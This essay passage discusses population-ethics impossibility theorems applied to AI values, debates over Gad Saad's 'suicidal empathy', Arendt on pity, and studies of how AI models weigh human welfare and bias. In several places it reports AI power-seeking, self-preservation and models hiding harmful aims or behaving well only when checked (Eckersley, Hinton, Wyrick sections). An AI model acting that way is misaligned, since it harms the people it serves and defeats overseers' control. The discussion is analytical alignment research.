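Gloor's argument concerns which values to give a machine. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that its designers should not give it a complete ranking of outcomes at all. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, was writing about weapons, tools that allocate doctors' time, risk assessments in criminal courts and future systems that act without supervision. Such systems usually have an objective function, which lets them compare any two outcomes and pursue the better one. He applies theorems by the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who showed that no complete ranking of populations can meet certain conditions that most people find hard to deny. The simplest theorem has four, which apply when other things are equal:

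1. Quality: some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
2. Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living does not make a population worse.
3. Inequality aversion: for any group of well-off people, any lower level of welfare and any level in between, there is some larger number of people at the lower level for which it would be at least as good if everyone had the level in between.
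4. Egalitarian dominance: of two equal populations of the same size, the one in which everybody is better off is better.

Suppose the happy world, ten billion people at 80, is the population that the quality condition requires. We raise them to 81 and add people at 0.01. Dominance addition implies that this makes things no worse. If we add enough people, inequality aversion implies that it would be at least as good for everyone to have 0.05. Egalitarian dominance implies that it would be better for everyone to have 0.1 than 0.05. A crowded world at 0.1 is therefore better than the happy world. But the quality condition says that the happy world is at least as good as any such crowded world, so no ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

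Another of Arrhenius's theorems shows that any complete ranking implies at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. For example, maximising average welfare avoids the repugnant conclusion but implies that adding a few tortured people can be better than adding many mildly happy ones, because the larger group would lower the average more. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) stress in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that the difficulty affects every moral theory on which welfare matters, not just the total view.

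According to Eckersley, training a machine on human choices would not help, because the people who train it share the conflicting intuitions. If the machine turns their choices into a complete ranking, that ranking must still violate one of the conditions. He thinks it would be irresponsible to build in any one of the unwelcome conclusions while people disagree so widely about which to accept. This would rule out Huemer's solution.

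Eckersley proposes making the machine explicitly uncertain. It could use a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that such a ranking must leave at least two comparisons in the cycle open, because settling all but one would settle the last. The machine could instead assign probabilities to different rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each must add up to at least 100 percent, and at least one must be 25 percent or more. In general, if a theorem involves *n* conditions in a cycle, at least one probability of violation must be 1/*n* or more.

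An AI system that cannot rank its options still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could ask a person, do nothing, choose at random or look for a better option, and admits that none of these is ideal. If the system can estimate how likely each option is to be best, it could take the likeliest one when that option leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

A machine that applied this rule to one pair of options at a time could go in circles. Suppose it assigns a probability of 75 percent to each of the four conditions, the highest it can give all of them at once. It would move from the happy world to the mixed world, then to the world with everyone at 0.05, then to the crowded world and back to the happy one, with 75 percent confidence at each step. Raising the margin would stop this, but the machine would then ask a human supervisor, who probably has the same conflicting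 intuitions. Comparing all the options at once would also stop it, though the machine might then judge them equally likely to be best.

Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord have argued that an agent who weighs how much is at stake under each theory will largely follow the total view when populations are large enough, even if she thinks it is probably false, because the potential gains and losses are so much larger on that view. Uncertainty would then lead back to the repugnant conclusion. Eckersley's rule avoids this by counting only how likely an option is to be best, but it therefore leaves out how terrible the option would be if the machine were wrong.

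The theorems also apply to fewer real decisions than Eckersley's examples suggest. They compare populations of different sizes, while a hospital deciding which patient to treat first chooses among people who already exist. Eckersley conjectures that goals such as freedom, knowledge and fairness conflict in similar ways. This is plausible, but the four conditions don't establish it. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, doubt that the repugnant conclusion is much of an obstacle to public policy.

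Eckersley also wants machines to be uncertain because he conjectures that powerful agents that are sure of their open-ended goals will nearly always try to disempower others. He compares them to totalitarian movements that were sure they knew what was best. Uncertain agents, he conjectures, will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of goals. He proves neither conjecture. Money, computing power and control are useful for almost any goal, so an uncertain machine might still try to acquire them. Uncertainty would be more likely to keep it from doing things it could not undo. If Metzinger's superintelligence thought there was a substantial chance that our wish to live was not a bias, Eckersley's rule could require it to ask us before acting, and Metzinger expects that nearly everyone would refuse.

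## The claim that empathy endangers the person or society that feels it

Metzinger's machine concludes, out of compassion, that it would be best if no conscious beings existed in future. The Canadian marketing professor Gad Saad thinks people in Western countries are already destroying their societies through misplaced empathy. His book *Suicidal Empathy: Dying to Be Kind* became a bestseller in May 2026, but the phrase had spread earlier, partly because Elon Musk used it. In February 2025 Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "the fundamental weakness of Western civilization is empathy".

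Neither man opposes all empathy. Wolf's *Elon Musk wants to save Western civilization from empathy* reports that Musk also said people should care about others. He was objecting to California's public health insurance for undocumented immigrants and described empathy as a "bug" that others exploit. In the National Post interview *'The West is really a miracle'* (2026), Saad said that a social species needs empathy, provided people feel the right amount for the right targets. In his book, he calls empathy a noble virtue.

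### Saad's argument

Saad's argument can be put as follows:

1. Empathy evolved because it helps people live together, and it still does when they feel the right amount for the right people.
2. People who mean harm can trigger it too, by seeming weak or mistreated.
3. Someone who feels for a wrongdoer tends to favour him over his victims.
4. Many influential people in Western countries do this, and they base public policy on it.
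5. Such policies encourage wrongdoing and weaken the society that adopts them.
6. Therefore misplaced empathy endangers Western societies and could eventually destroy them.

Saad explains the fourth premise as the result of "parasitic ideas" such as cultural relativism, which he says stops people from condemning cruel customs, and of guilt about being lucky enough to be born in the West. His remedy is to choose the targets of empathy more carefully, within "rational boundaries rooted in reciprocity".

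Saad is vague about which feeling he means. Valerie Stivers, who reviewed the book for UnHerd, reports that he considers the academic distinctions between empathy, compassion and sympathy unnecessary for his purposes. *Suicidal Empathy Misdiagnoses A Real Societal Problem*, a review in The Objective Standard, argues that he mostly means misdirected compassion, since a person can share a criminal's feelings in order to understand him without wanting to help him. Saad's examples fit this reading, because they concern people who help or excuse the wrong person, and few depend on anyone sharing a feeling. If his argument succeeds, it therefore counts against the compassion that Bloom recommends as much as against emotional empathy.

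### How Stuckey, Rigney and Bloom differ from Saad

Dalhousie University's *MAGA’s ‘war on empathy’ might not be original, but it is dangerous* (2025) groups Saad with two Christian writers, the podcaster Allie Beth Stuckey, who wrote *Toxic Empathy* (2024), and the pastor Joe Rigney, who wrote *The Sin of Empathy* (2025). But Stuckey and Rigney mainly worry that empathy leads Christians to approve of sin.

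In *Is ‘Toxic Empathy’ Pulling Christians To The Left?*, an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Stuckey calls empathy neutral. Another mother once helped her in an airport when she was close to tears, struggling with too many bags and a runaway three-year-old. A few weeks later, Stuckey recognised the same stress in a stranger and carried the woman's bag. She thinks empathy becomes toxic when it leads people to validate lies, affirm sin or support destructive policies. One of her examples is Samantha, a Texan who learned twenty weeks into her pregnancy that her baby had a fatal condition. State law did not allow Samantha to have an abortion. Stuckey complains that public radio's account made people feel for Samantha and forget the baby, Halo, whom Stuckey considers the actual victim.

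Bloom would recognise the complaint that attention to one sufferer hides another, but it doesn't settle what the law should be. Someone can picture Halo as vividly as Stuckey does and still think the decision belonged to Samantha. Stuckey's conclusion depends on her beliefs about the moral status of a fetus and about what God commands, and a reader who rejects those beliefs will not reach it by feeling less empathy.

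Rigney objects to what he calls untethered empathy. In a New York Times article excerpted alongside Douthat's interview, Jennifer Szalai reports that he applies this objection to the case of a 12-year-old raped by her stepfather, and thinks that granting her request for an abortion would show "empathetic myopia". He prefers a compassion that seeks a person's lasting good even when others call it heartless. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the Catholic bishop Robert Barron making a related claim, that love primarily means willing another's good, not feeling what the other feels. Bloom could agree with that, but he judges a person's good by her welfare, while Rigney judges it by what he believes God wants for her.

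Bloom complains that empathy helps strangers too little, whereas Saad thinks Westerners do too much for some of them. The Bulwark's *The Smugness of Anti-Empathy Politics* notes the irony that Saad attacks liberals for being too afraid of seeming racist, while Bloom warns that a morality based on empathy easily becomes racist. They also disagree about punishment. Saad thinks empathy makes people lenient with offenders, while Bloom, as quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, associates empathy with war.

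### Helping people who do not help back

The second premise is plainly true. The murderer Ted Bundy, for example, wore a sling and asked young women to help him carry things to his car. Saad's most striking case is Martha McKay. Travis Lewis murdered her mother and cousin during a burglary when he was sixteen. McKay forgave him, visited him in prison and petitioned for his early release. She also gave him a job in the house where he had killed them, and he then murdered her too.

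McKay took a terrible risk, but a case chosen because of how it ended can't show how large such risks usually are. Estimating that would also require counting the people who forgave a killer and came to no harm.

Quillette's *Playing Gad*, a review that accepts Saad's basic point, gives an example of how people can misjudge such risks. Jane takes in a homeless man called James, who begins to abuse her. She puts up with it because she thinks she would behave that way only if something dreadful had happened to her. She makes the mistake Batson warned about by imagining herself in James's place instead of asking what he is like. With better cognitive empathy, she might have realized that James belonged in a rehabilitation clinic rather than her guest bedroom. She could then have asked him to leave without caring about him any less.

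Game theorists study exploitation with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose whether to help or to defect. If both help, they earn 3 points each. If both defect, they earn 1 each. If only one helps, the helper earns 0 and the defector 5. Someone who always helps a partner who always defects will therefore have nothing after ten rounds, while the partner will have 50 points. Saad seems to have this in mind when he says that absolute pacifists will always be victims, in a passage apparently from his book that appears in Stihi.ru's *misguided empathy* (2026). (Pacifists are an odd example, because a person can refuse on principle to fight an attacker for whom she feels nothing.)

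A player can protect herself with a strategy called tit for tat. She helps in the first round and then copies whatever her partner did last. Against a constant defector she loses only the first round, so after ten rounds she has 9 points and he has 14. With a partner who also plays tit for tat, she earns 30 points, while two constant defectors would earn 10 each. But if either tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, the two take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3, until another mistake changes the pattern.

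In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a large population in which players made such mistakes and successful strategies spread. Defectors did best at first, because they had plenty of helpers to exploit. When those helpers had nearly disappeared, a few players close to tit for tat began to prosper by helping one another. "Generous tit for tat", which always returns help but forgives about one defection in three, then replaced them.

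That fraction follows from the payoffs. A player who defects once against a helpful partner gains 2 points, because he earns 5 instead of 3. If he goes back to helping and she retaliates, he earns 0 in the next round instead of 3. If she forgives a third of the time, he loses an average of 2 points in that round, which cancels his gain. If she forgave more often, occasional cheating would gain him points overall.

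The simulation supports Saad's demand for reciprocity. Nowak and Sigmund later found that once everyone cooperates, unconditional helpers do as well as anyone else, so their numbers can drift upwards until defectors find victims again. This is closer to what Saad fears. But the simulation does not support his view of punishment. Saad told the National Post that anyone who has committed three felonies has used up his second chances and that it is time to "throw away the key". Generous tit for tat goes back to helping as soon as the other player does, however often that player has defected. Saad could reply that prison also keeps dangerous people away from their victims, which the game does not model.

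The game also leaves out people who can't return help. A baby, or an adult as disabled as Eva Kittay's daughter, would lose everyone's help under a strict rule of reciprocity, though neither is exploiting anyone.

### Why visible feeling can pay

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that feelings which seem to put people at a disadvantage can make them better off. Suppose two people want to open a restaurant. One would cook and the other would keep the accounts, and each could cheat without the other finding out. If both care only about money, neither can trust the other, and they miss out on a profitable business. A woman who would feel awful about cheating her partner is a safer choice, but only if he can tell she would feel that way. Frank thinks people often can, because faces and voices reveal feelings that are hard to fake.

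Under the same payoffs, whether helpers do better than cheats depends on how often helpers find each other. Suppose that half the people in a town are helpers and half are cheats, and that everyone finds a partner for a single round. If nobody can tell them apart, helpers average 1.5 points and cheats 3. If helpers recognise one another well enough that 80 percent of them find a helpful partner, and only 20 percent of cheats do, helpers average 2.4 points and cheats 1.8. If cheats learn to imitate kindness, so that 60 percent of helpers and 40 percent of cheats find a helpful partner, helpers average 1.8 points and cheats 2.6. Helpers score higher than cheats only if more than about 71 percent of them find each other.

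Frank and two psychologists, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, tested whether strangers can make such judgments. Students talked for half an hour, then played one round in private and predicted what the others would do. More than half of the players expected to defect did so, compared with about a quarter of all players. The predictions were well above chance, but the students were not practised con artists.

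Frank's argument counts against Saad's advice that people deploy empathy "in a strategically discriminating manner". The restaurant owner trusts his partner because her feelings would stop her from cheating even when it would pay. If she could decide when to feel for him, she could stop whenever cheating was profitable. Saad can still advise her to choose her partners carefully, as Frank would, but she is trustworthy because she cannot fully control her feelings once she has chosen.

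### Empathy, fear and principle in public policy

The third premise needs an explanation of why empathy should favour wrongdoers in particular. In Batson's experiment, participants favoured the child whose voice they had heard. People may likewise favour either an offender or his victim, depending on whose story they hear. When a Venezuelan who was in the United States illegally murdered Laken Riley, a nursing student in Georgia, the public's empathy did not benefit him. The murder helped persuade Congress to pass a harsher immigration law named after Riley.

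Saad uses the same murder as an example of suicidal empathy, because the district attorney, who opposes the death penalty, did not seek it. The Objective Standard's reviewer replies that the district attorney sought life without parole, with the support of Riley's family, and that nobody could reasonably call this suicidal. Opponents of the death penalty also worry about executing innocent people and giving the state the power to kill, and neither concern requires empathy for murderers.

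Policies that protect unpopular people often rest on rights or law, which apply whether or not anyone feels empathy for them. In the 1970s the American Civil Liberties Union defended the right of neo-Nazis to march in Skokie, a town where many Holocaust survivors lived. Its lawyer, David Goldberger, was Jewish and is unlikely to have acted out of sympathy for his clients. He believed that a government able to silence them could silence anyone. Similarly, a country may take in refugees because it has signed a treaty that forbids sending them back to persecution. Critics can argue that the treaty is out of date, but that objection concerns law and cost rather than empathy.

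A fair test of whether empathy is behind a policy is whether its supporters would keep it for people they disliked. Goldberger would, but a judge who gave shorter sentences only to burglars who wept in court would not.

Saad's most serious public example is the abuse of girls by gangs in British towns. Eyre, in *Suicidal empathy*, quotes him as writing that the police and government declined to intervene "lest they might be accused of bigotry". But fear of an accusation is concern for oneself. In her 2014 inquiry into Rotherham, Alexis Jay estimated that men had sexually exploited about 1,400 children there over sixteen years. She found that some council staff were nervous about naming the abusers' ethnic origin because they might seem racist, and that the police had regarded many of the girls with contempt. An officer who had felt what those girls were going through would have been more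 likely to investigate.

In *Gad Saad's Empathy Alibi?*, Saunders (2026) argues that Saad has noticed a real problem but is wrong to call it empathy. The officials in Rotherham protected their reputations while other people's children suffered. Saunders argues that real empathy takes effort, is often avoided and favours one's own side, so it could hardly make a society love its enemies. Institutions can still reward people for *displaying* compassion when others suffer the consequences. He would therefore hold decision-makers accountable for results rather than ask them to feel less. He adds that politicians can also win applause for displays of toughness that harm others.

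Saunders's explanation fits Rotherham better than Saad's does, but he separates real empathy from display too sharply. Citing Batson, he says that people who feel real empathy bear its burdens themselves. But the participants who moved Sheri up the waiting list apparently felt real concern, and their decision harmed other sick children. Saunders also suggests that someone who drops a position once it starts to hurt him was probably posing. Yet Cameron found that people avoid empathy when it takes effort, so a person may also drop a sincere concern because it has become too hard to keep up.

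Musk's example is mostly a dispute about money and about his theory that Democrats bring in immigrants to gain voters. Wolf points out that noncitizens cannot legally vote in federal elections and that people who enter illegally have no direct route to citizenship. Supporters of the Californian insurance argued that treating illnesses early costs less than treating them in emergency rooms. The programme cost more than the state had expected, and California stopped enrolling new undocumented adults in January 2026. Whether or not that decision was right, the state was able to reverse part of a costly policy before it damaged civilisation.

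Freedman (2026) reports in *The war against empathy* that Robert Jenrick, of Britain's Reform party, has used Saad's phrase to argue for halving welfare spending on working-age adults. Jenrick wrote that leaving young people on benefits is neglect, not compassion. If he is right, voters who care about those young people should support him, and he doesn't need to warn them against empathy.

### The evidence about whole societies

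According to the publisher's description on Apple Books, Saad's *Suicidal Empathy* will show why empathy in politics leads to the collapse of civilisation. Saad supports this claim mostly with individual cases, but he also cites correlations. A favourable review in The Washington Times (2026) quotes him as saying that more empathic people tend to support more government intervention. Unbekoming, in a piece also titled *Suicidal Empathy*, adds that Saad reports similar links with support for communism and for censorship to protect people's feelings, and that women score higher on empathy than men.

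These correlations concern what individuals believe, so they are evidence of decline only if someone first shows that the policies in question ruin societies. Denmark has had high taxes and a generous welfare state for decades, and it is still rich, orderly and unusually trusting.

If empathy were destroying the West, we might also expect Westerners to have more of it than other people, or more than they used to. In 2017 William Chopik and colleagues compared questionnaire answers from more than 100,000 people in 63 countries. Ecuador, Saudi Arabia and Peru had the highest average scores, and the United States came seventh. Sara Konrath and colleagues found that American students' scores fell between 1979 and 2009, though they have risen since. Saad dates the groundwork for suicidal empathy to about thirty years ago, and the rate of violent crime in the United States has roughly halved since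 then. These measures are crude, and the questionnaires record only how caring people say they are, but Saad offers no better comparison between countries or periods.

He relies instead on analogies. One that Stivers describes is about female sperm whales, which form a protective ring around their young. The ring works against natural predators but makes the whales easy targets for hunters. The example shows that a useful instinct can become dangerous in new conditions, but not that this has happened to human empathy. Stivers calls the proof "vibes-based at best", although she finds the basic idea sensible.

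Admirers value Saad's book for connecting so many things. Washington Examiner's *Gad Saad, the doctor who diagnosed the West* (2026) compares it to a unified theory in physics because it traces diversity programmes, open borders and lenience towards criminals to a single cause. Saad's idea helped the reviewer understand why activists who had marched for black victims fell silent when the victims were Jews. But feeling for one group and ignoring another is the bias that Bloom describes, and the reviewer's complaint is that the activists felt too little for Jews. The Spectator's *The benevolence trap* goes further than most reviews and uses "socialism" as the general name for the disease.

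Critics object that Saad blames suicidal empathy for so much that the concept explains very little. His examples include an unpopular Jaguar advertisement and Twitter's ban on Donald Trump after the attack on the Capitol. The Objective Standard's reviewer found no evidence that empathy inspired the advertisement. He also notes that Saad offers no criterion for when misplaced empathy becomes suicidal, and that Saad treats parasitic ideas sometimes as the cause of suicidal empathy and sometimes as its effect. In *What ‘Suicidal Empathy’ gets wrong about the human person*, published in the Jesuit magazine America, the theologian Stephen Pope (2026) judged Saad's suggestions about how to allocate resources badly mistaken.

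The fifth premise is therefore plausible for some policies and unsupported for societies as a whole. A city that never detained violent people would become more dangerous, and sympathy for them might be part of the reason. To show that empathy can destroy a civilisation, Saad would also have to show that voters and courts can't notice and correct such a mistake.

### Arendt on boundless pity

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt argued in *On Revolution* (1963) that the French Revolution, which began with demands for liberty, ended in the Terror partly because Robespierre and his allies made pity for the suffering poor the highest political virtue. People online often credit her with a warning that the death of empathy is an early sign of barbarism, but Szalai found no record that she said it.

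Arendt distinguished pity from compassion, by which she meant suffering with one particular person, something close to emotional empathy. She thought compassion had little role in politics, because people who feel it want to relieve the sufferer at once and have no patience for persuasion and compromise. In her account, pity is felt for a multitude seen from a distance. Because the multitude's misery is limitless, so is the pity, and anyone who stands in its way begins to look like an enemy of the people. She wrote that pity of this kind has "a greater capacity for cruelty than cruelty itself", and cited a petition that urged the revolutionary assembly to be inhuman out of pity and love for humanity.

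Saad worries that people who pity wrongdoers will fail to defend themselves. The revolutionaries Arendt describes defended themselves ferociously, and the harm fell on the people they sent to the guillotine. Her argument applies to any politician who points to victims' suffering to justify harshness, including one who uses murdered women to argue for treating all migrants as a threat.

Arendt's account of the Terror is open to dispute. France was fighting foreign armies and a civil war in 1793, and frightened governments have killed their opponents without appealing to pity. Robespierre may also have used the language of pity to justify killings he wanted for other reasons. Arendt's argument better explains how people excuse cruelty than what caused the Terror.

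She preferred solidarity, a settled commitment to the common interest of the oppressed and everyone else. Suffering may awaken it, but reason guides it, and it can include the rich as well as the poor. She also admired the American Revolution, whose leaders were not driven by pity and built institutions that lasted. But she acknowledged that they could ignore misery partly because slavery hid much of it from them. By her figures, about 400,000 black people and fewer than two million white people lived in the colonies in the mid-eighteenth century. The constitution the founders wrote left most black Americans enslaved.

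## How an AI system should weigh human welfare

Arendt thought pity was a poor guide for people with power over many others, and AI systems are beginning to gain some of that power. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) reports that employers already use them to screen job applications, and that organisations are considering them for decisions about loans, housing and welfare. The designers of these systems have to decide how much weight a system should give to the person it is dealing with, and how much to everyone else its decision affects.

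One proposal is that an AI system should weigh everyone's interests impartially, because it need not share human fatigue and favouritism. Another is that it needs something like care, because a system that understood people's feelings but was indifferent to them would be dangerous.

### Impartial machines

Some critics of empathy favour empathic AI. In 2024 Bloom, Cameron and two colleagues published an article praising it. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) summarises the argument that a chatbot simulating empathy does not tire, so it could support people whom nobody else has the time or inclination to comfort.

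This argument works well for comfort, which a chatbot can give to a million people at once. It is weaker for allocating scarce money or medicine, where helping one person means refusing another and the system must also lack human favouritism.

In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave psychological tests to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On a test of working out what people would feel in various situations, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.80 and psychology students averaged 0.71. On a questionnaire about sharing other people's emotions, GPT-4o scored 14 and students about 44. They concluded that such models can offer emotional support without fatigue or bias.

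The evidence is weaker than it looks. On a third test, about white lies and double bluffs, the best models outscored every human group, but those groups were all children aged twelve or younger. The emotion questionnaire asks respondents to describe themselves, and developers train many models to deny having feelings, so a low score may only reflect that training. Even a model that feels nothing can favour some people over others, because it learns from text written by people with such biases.

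Festor and colleagues asked 641 people to rate advice for a friend facing a break-up. On a five-point scale, participants rated the writer's understanding of the friend higher for AI-written advice (4.08) than for human-written advice (3.56). They also rated the writer's motivation to help higher (4.23 against 3.92), but saw no clear difference in how far the writer shared the friend's emotions. These ratings measure how advice reads, so a hospital cannot use them to predict how the same model would treat a patient who is not in the conversation.

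### Machines that care

A system that only models feelings may remind people of a psychopath, who often knows which acts others call wrong but does not care. Wyrick (2025) similarly argues in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* that if an AI has only cognitive empathy, its ethics may be a tactical facade, and that a superintelligent system could hide harmful aims behind it. Wyrick therefore wants developers to build in something like emotional empathy. Wyrick trained small neural networks on a cooperative game about a frog and a toad. Under some conditions, the networks came to represent their own distress and the other player's in similar ways.

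Wyrick concedes that emotional empathy makes people favour their own group, so an AI system that copied it could copy that fault too. The comparison with psychopaths is only partly right. A con man harms people because he wants their money, and would be harmless if he wanted nothing from them. A language model has whatever aims its training gave it, and these may include helping people. The better objection is that a model might behave well only while somebody is checking, and its understanding of people would help it hide this.

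Building a machine that really feels might not solve the problem. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) reviews decades of work on robots that display empathy. Lim once gave a robot simple "feelings" based on its physical condition, such as hunger when its battery was low, and had human caregivers praise and comfort it. But Lim and Yalçin doubt that anyone should build a robot that can truly feel sorry for people. It would have to be able to suffer, and making it suffer may be wrong. It would also want to get rid of whatever caused its pain, possibly including the people who came to it for sympathy. In a human, this reaction would be personal distress, which the human could relieve by walking away.

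The best-known proposal for caring machines comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. He presented it at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. As Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, he argued roughly as follows:

1. Any intelligent AI agent will soon try to stay alive and to gain more control.
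2. People will not stay safe from a more intelligent agent by trying to dominate it.
3. The only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.
4. Therefore developers should give AI "maternal instincts" towards people.

Hinton added that most such systems would not want to lose the instinct, because they would not want us to die. TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"* reports that he admitted the technical details were unclear, and that Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision pioneer, called his idea "the wrong way to frame it" and argued for "human-centered AI" instead.

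The third premise exaggerates what babies control. A baby can get its mother to feed it at three in the morning, but it has no say in where the family lives or whether she goes back to work. Good mothers also overrule their children constantly. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's worry that powerful AI might spoil us and make us passive. Christian points out that a caregiver often goes against what someone wants now for that person's own good. A mother does this so that her child will one day manage without her, but in Hinton's analogy humans remain babies forever.

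Maternal love is also partial. An AI devoted to its user might behave like Kauppinen's pushy mother, who elbows other people's children aside. Hinton could reply that the AI should regard everyone as its child. But it would then have to choose between its children whenever they needed the same thing, and maternal instinct is no guide to making that choice among eight billion people.

Balogh (2026) reports in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* that when Hinton was asked in November 2025 whether work on his idea had begun, he answered, "Not really." Balogh has tried the idea in a tiny simulated world, where people called Anna and Béla get thirsty and ask for water. An artificial agent can bring the water before a deadline or carry on with a task that earns it a reward. Sometimes the water contains poison, and the agent has to replace it first. A "mother" network trains the agent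 to judge harm and is then removed.

Balogh proves that an agent whose goals and information exclude what happens to other people will learn the same behaviour whichever outcomes its designers label harmful. Concern for others therefore has to come from outside the agent's own reward, and Balogh supplies it as a veto. The agent scores each action from 0 to 1 for how acceptable it is to the people affected, and may choose only actions that score at least 0.5. It then picks whichever of those brings it the most reward. A fixed penalty for causing harm would be less secure, because a large enough reward could outweigh it.

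This rule protects one thirsty person well, but it would be useless for dividing scarce goods. When an action affects several people, its score is the lowest score for any of them. If no action reaches 0.5, the agent may take any action that ties for the highest score. Suppose twenty people are thirsty and there is clean water for ten. Somebody will go thirsty whatever the agent does, so serving ten people scores no higher than serving none, and the rule would let the agent ignore all twenty and finish its own task.

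### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, combines care with impartiality. The company wants Claude to care about the people it talks to and others its actions affect. Claude should consider users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes, and should not encourage dependence that they would reject on reflection.

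Anthropic does not ask Claude to serve everyone equally. When Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent its interests. When a request might harm third parties, Claude should weigh how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. Anthropic also recommends the golden rule and the veil of ignorance, a test in which people choose rules without knowing whose position they will occupy.

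OpenAI's Model Spec is more cautious about care for humanity at large. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI says it wants to empower users and developers and to prevent serious harm to users or others. Its models should help distressed people feel heard, avoid flattering them, and treat similar cases alike. But a model should not act solely to benefit humanity unless someone has told it to. A model that followed this rule could not act on a conclusion like that of Metzinger's superintelligence, even if its reasons were compassionate.

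Neither company gives a formula for weighing a user's welfare against a stranger's. People manage without one too, but developers can test a model on thousands of cases and measure the weights its answers imply.

### Ten Americans for one Japanese

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, carried out the most widely discussed test of this kind. They gave models pairs of outcomes, asked which they preferred, and allowed only the answers A and B. They then assigned each outcome a score, or utility, that best predicted the model's choices. For lives in each country, they fitted a curve:

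*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

*N* is the number of lives, *a* measures how strongly the model responds to numbers, and *b* measures how much it favours the country. An exchange rate compares how many lives from each of two countries give equal utility. GPT-4o valued about ten American lives the same as one Japanese life. It also valued American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Mazeika and colleagues say that the model may deny these preferences when asked about them directly.

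The curve can make a slight preference look large. Suppose saving ten times as many people raises an outcome's utility by only 0.2, and the model gives Japan a bonus of 0.2. One Japanese life then equals ten American lives. If saving ten times as many people raised utility by only 0.1, the same bonus would make one Japanese life equal to a hundred American lives. The rate of ten to one may therefore come largely from the model's weak response to the number of people saved, the fault Bloom finds in empathy. A logarithmic curve has this fault even within one country, because going from one life saved to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred.

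The forced choice is another weakness. A model that considered two outcomes equally good would still have to pick one, and if it always picked the same one, it would seem to have a preference. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that the result depended on forcing a choice, because GPT-4o mostly chose a neutral answer when they offered one. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the scores hardly changed when they translated the questions, reworded them or put them in programming logs, but each version still forced a choice. However, tie-breaking is a poor explanation if a model actually picks one Japanese life over nine American ones when given those two options directly.

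A model's stated preferences may also differ from what it does. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave their highest-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may answer differently.

### Dividing $10,000

Lukk's test is closer to a real decision and includes models from 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Fourteen models read appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education and divided $10,000 among the applicants. Lukk wrote the appeals after studying 1.3 million campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe, and used applicants' names to suggest their race and sex.

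When the appeals were identical except for the names, nearly every model gave everyone the same amount. Lukk then disguised the test by giving each applicant a different story, while balancing the stories across groups. Equal splits almost disappeared when race varied. The average gap between white applicants and other groups rose from $36 to $121, and between men and women from $25 to $102. The models may have detected that the obvious version was a test of bias, or it may have resembled examples from their training. Equal shares are also the right answer when only the names differ, but then the names should not have affected the amounts in the disguised version either.

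These gaps were small, and their direction depended on the task. Models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated applicants one at a time, but put Asian applicants behind white ones when they ranked applicants side by side.

How someone came to need money mattered much more. Applicants whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a lay-off, received $469 more on average than those who had brought it on themselves, for example by quitting a job. Those who had quit or done something similar received $691 more than people whose trouble had a stigmatised cause, such as drinking. A drinker who had started treatment received $795 more than one who had not. In surveys, people judge welfare claimants in much the same way, so the models have apparently learned our ideas about who deserves help.

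An impartial system can consider facts such as whether an applicant is in treatment. A charity may reasonably give more to someone in treatment if the money is more likely to keep him housed. But if the charity wants to help according to need alone, a model that reads applicants' stories will change that policy without making the change apparent.

### Victims, in-groups and sad users

Other studies test models for human biases. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, told five models about Lucia, a student who lends a classmate her iPad. In one version the classmate returns it, and in the other the classmate accidentally breaks it. The accident reveals nothing about Lucia's character, but all five models rated her 0.5 to 1.9 points more moral and trustworthy on a nine-point scale when she was a victim. In an earlier experiment, people had rated a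 victim 0.5 points higher. Liu ran each version only ten times per model, and a single story is limited evidence about courts. Still, an official who used such a model to judge claimants' honesty might unknowingly favor those who mentioned being wronged.

Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, told four models to answer as a member of a racial, national or religious group. The models then read about an event in someone's life and rated the strength of that person's emotion from 0 to 100. They mostly gave higher ratings when the person belonged to their assigned group. In a small Llama model, the gap was 1.7 standard deviations for race and 2.4 for nationality. In a much larger Llama model, those gaps were only 0.7 and 0.3, and the gap for religion was slightly reversed.

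The differences may be smaller than those figures suggest. The standard deviation measures how much the *average* ratings varied between pairs of groups, and averages over thousands of events may differ by only a few points out of 100. The instructions also asked the models to play a role, and a model that accurately imitates a biased person may be less biased when it speaks as itself. The study is more useful as a warning to companies that give chatbots a human identity than as a measure of how chatbots ordinarily treat people.

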